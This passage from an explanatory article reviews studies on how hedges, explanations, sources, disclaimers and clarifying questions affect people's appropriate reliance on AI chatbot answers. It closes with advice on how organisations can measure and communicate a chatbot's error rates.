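First-person hedges reduced overreliance by about 15 points, with no sign of more underreliance overall. They did so even though the researchers had placed them at random, so a hedge carried no information about whether the answer was right. The hedges seem to have worked by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, participants said they had searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Hedges would probably help people less if they had no easy way to check.

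When the AI's answer was right, people were less accurate if it came with a hedge, by 4 points for first-person hedges and 12 for general ones. The breakdown by right and wrong answers was exploratory. People without any AI still did best overall.

The exact wording of an answer also strongly affects whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% when it began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% when it began "I am certain it's". An overconfident model can therefore lead many people to rely on wrong answers.

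More detailed signals don't necessarily help more. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared showing uncertainty for single tokens, relations within an answer and the whole answer. Marking single tokens made people agree with the AI more often but didn't make them better at detecting errors. Marking relations led them to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, whereas the hedges had increased both. People may treat unmarked text as already checked, or the marks as a substitute for checking.

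### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In principle, explanations let readers spot bad reasoning, and sources let them check claims. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested both with 308 people, who each answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictional model. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Each participant saw some answers with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither.

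| | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, participants agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, so they reduced underreliance and increased overreliance. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources cancelled most of that reduction.

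This is one of the most encouraging results, but 189 of the 308 people never clicked a source. Sources also raised people's confidence in their final answers when the model was wrong. The researchers had found the sources to be real, relevant and mostly accurate, which users of an ordinary chatbot can't assume.

Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. For example, one answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. However, only three of the twelve wrong explanations were inconsistent, and the answers to those questions may have been easier to doubt for other reasons.

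### Three measures in one trial

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three measures in a randomised trial with 400 people. The first was a disclaimer after each answer that reminded people to verify the answer and adapt it to their problem. The second highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The third left out the final answer, so people had to work it out from the model's reasoning.

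Participants first answered on their own, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers analysed only cases where the advice differed from the first answer. These results are for two hard logic questions from a law school admission test.

| | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
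| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| No final answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

All three measures reduced overreliance, but only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of good advice followed to bad advice followed, the researchers' measure of appropriate reliance. None of the three significantly improved that ratio on the other task, estimating the number of beans in a jar from photographs. Leaving out the final number on the bean task reduced the share of harmful advice that had any influence from 85% to 57%, but it also reduced the share of useful advice that had any influence from 91% to 67%.

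The ratio can make a measure look good even if it leads people to reject nearly all advice. Someone who follows only 10% of good advice and 5% of bad advice has a ratio of 2, better than any row in the table. Looking at the two percentages separately is therefore safer.

The disclaimer's success is also uncertain. The p-value for its effect on the ratio is 0.04, and the researchers made 36 comparisons with plain advice without correcting for multiple testing. The disclaimer may have done better than the notice in the medical trial because it was part of the answer, or because these participants relied on the AI more to begin with. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that never changes.

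### Declining, asking and suggesting

When a model declines to answer because it is unsure, users don't get to decide whether to rely on its answer. It also withholds some correct answers, as in the simulations by Yona and colleagues. There is little evidence of how people respond to such refusals. Blanchard and colleagues report that telling users outright that no source data exist has been effective against invented answers, but they doubt that a company's chatbot would do this unprompted.

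A chatbot can instead ask what the user needs before it answers. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested such clarifying questions with 180 people who each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. One of the three replies met every stated requirement, and the other two each broke one. For example, someone who needed a smart lock installed within a week might say they wanted a professional to do it, then get a plan that included one but missed the deadline.

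People who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the replies and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were most likely to miss a broken requirement when a question had covered that part of the decision. About 80% of all participants had said they always or often compared options and checked details themselves in daily life.

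Clarifying questions thus seem to raise acceptance of good and bad answers alike, which is the opposite of the problem with general warnings. This did harm in a trial where two thirds of the replies were faulty, but it would do less harm with a model that is usually right. In ordinary use, the questions should also improve the replies, which this trial was not designed to measure.

Asking users questions doesn't help when they have no idea what to ask for. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to offer concrete options when a user's wishes are vague. Someone who can't describe the tone they want for an essay may recognise it in one of several drafts. In a study with 75 people, this approach made writing tasks faster and more satisfying. It could reduce underreliance among people who never discover what a model can do, but the study didn't test that, or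 whether people noticed mistakes in the options.

### General or specific information

Most of these trials used an AI that was wrong at least half the time. That makes an effect on overreliance easier to detect but gives too little weight to correct answers that people reject. The table below uses the acceptance rates above to estimate how each measure changes the rate of appropriate reliance.

| Measure | Half of the answers are wrong | One in ten is wrong |
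|---|---|---|
| Longer text about ChatGPT | −5 points | −15 points |
| First-person hedges | +8 | +3 |
| Explanations | +3 | +9 |
| Sources | +8 | +7 |
| Disclaimer (logic questions) | +9 | +6 |
| Highlighted words (logic questions) | +2 | −11 |
| No final answer (logic questions) | +6 | −5 |

The last column assumes that people would accept the same shares of right and wrong answers if errors were rarer, which nobody has tested. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, and the trials used different tasks, so small gaps between rows mean little. But the table shows that a measure can help with a poor model and do harm with a good one. Both columns count rejecting a right answer and accepting a wrong one as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer is nine times as bad, the first column also applies to the model that is wrong one time in ten.

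Sources do well in both columns, and they give people information about the particular answer in front of them. Highlighted words do that too, yet they do badly. A signal about a single answer is useful only if it appears much more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose it marks a share h of the wrong answers and a share f of the right ones, and the bookkeeper from the first table sets every marked total aside. With 90 right totals and 10 wrong ones, this pays when

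10 · $5 · h > 90 · $1 · f,

so h has to be at least 1.8 times f. For a model that gets 98 totals in 100 right, it has to be 9.8 times f. The probability of a word is a poor signal by this standard, since a model can hesitate between two synonyms and be certain of a wrong number. Sources avoid the problem by making it cheaper to check, so that the user can find out whether the answer is right.

Information about how an AI does on a kind of task is less precise but easier to provide. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI tends to fail improved error detection and appropriate reliance on three tasks. Puppart and Aru cite another in which a short text explaining that an AI does worse on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance. Suppose a bookkeeper has 50 clean scans and 50 phone photos of invoices, and a chatbot misreads 0.5% of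 the scans and 20% of the photos. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes doesn't help the bookkeeper choose which invoices to check. A bookkeeper who knows both error rates can catch about 98% of the expected errors by checking only the photos.

The evidence therefore favours specific information over general warnings, as long as the information is accurate and easy to act on. But the evidence is far from conclusive, because a general disclaimer did well on the logic questions, and Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared how closely people check different kinds of content.

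### What an organisation can do now

An organisation shouldn't count on a warning to shift responsibility to its users. Blanchard and colleagues describe how Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer misleading information. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but a tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

The most useful information about limits is an error rate for the organisation's own work, and it can measure that itself.

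- **Test on real tasks.** The random sample of last year's invoices described earlier works for other tasks too, as long as the right answers are known. Staff should count errors separately for each kind of task.
- **Repeat the runs.** If the total changes when the same invoice goes through twice, someone should add it up by hand. This also works in daily use, as a warning about a single answer. It won't catch errors that the model makes every time, so the test still needs known answers.
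- **Record the configuration.** The VERSIO-AI checklist for researchers covers most of what to write down, and an organisation should add the product and plan.
- **Retest after updates, and also on a schedule,** because some changes come without notice. Suppose a chatbot used to get all of a fixed set of 50 invoices right. If its failure rate on such invoices has risen to 10%, the set will almost certainly reveal it (a 99.5% chance of at least one error). If the rate has risen only to 2%, the chance is 64%, so work with costly errors needs a larger set.

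The results should appear where people make the decision. A line next to the upload button could read "Photos: about one total in five is wrong. Please add these up yourself."

The organisation should also test that line. It can show the line to half of the staff, give everyone a practice batch of mostly right totals with some known errors mixed in, and count how many right and wrong totals each group accepts. The line works if the staff who see it reject more of the wrong totals and still accept nearly all the right ones. If they reject more of both, the line has only made them use the chatbot less.
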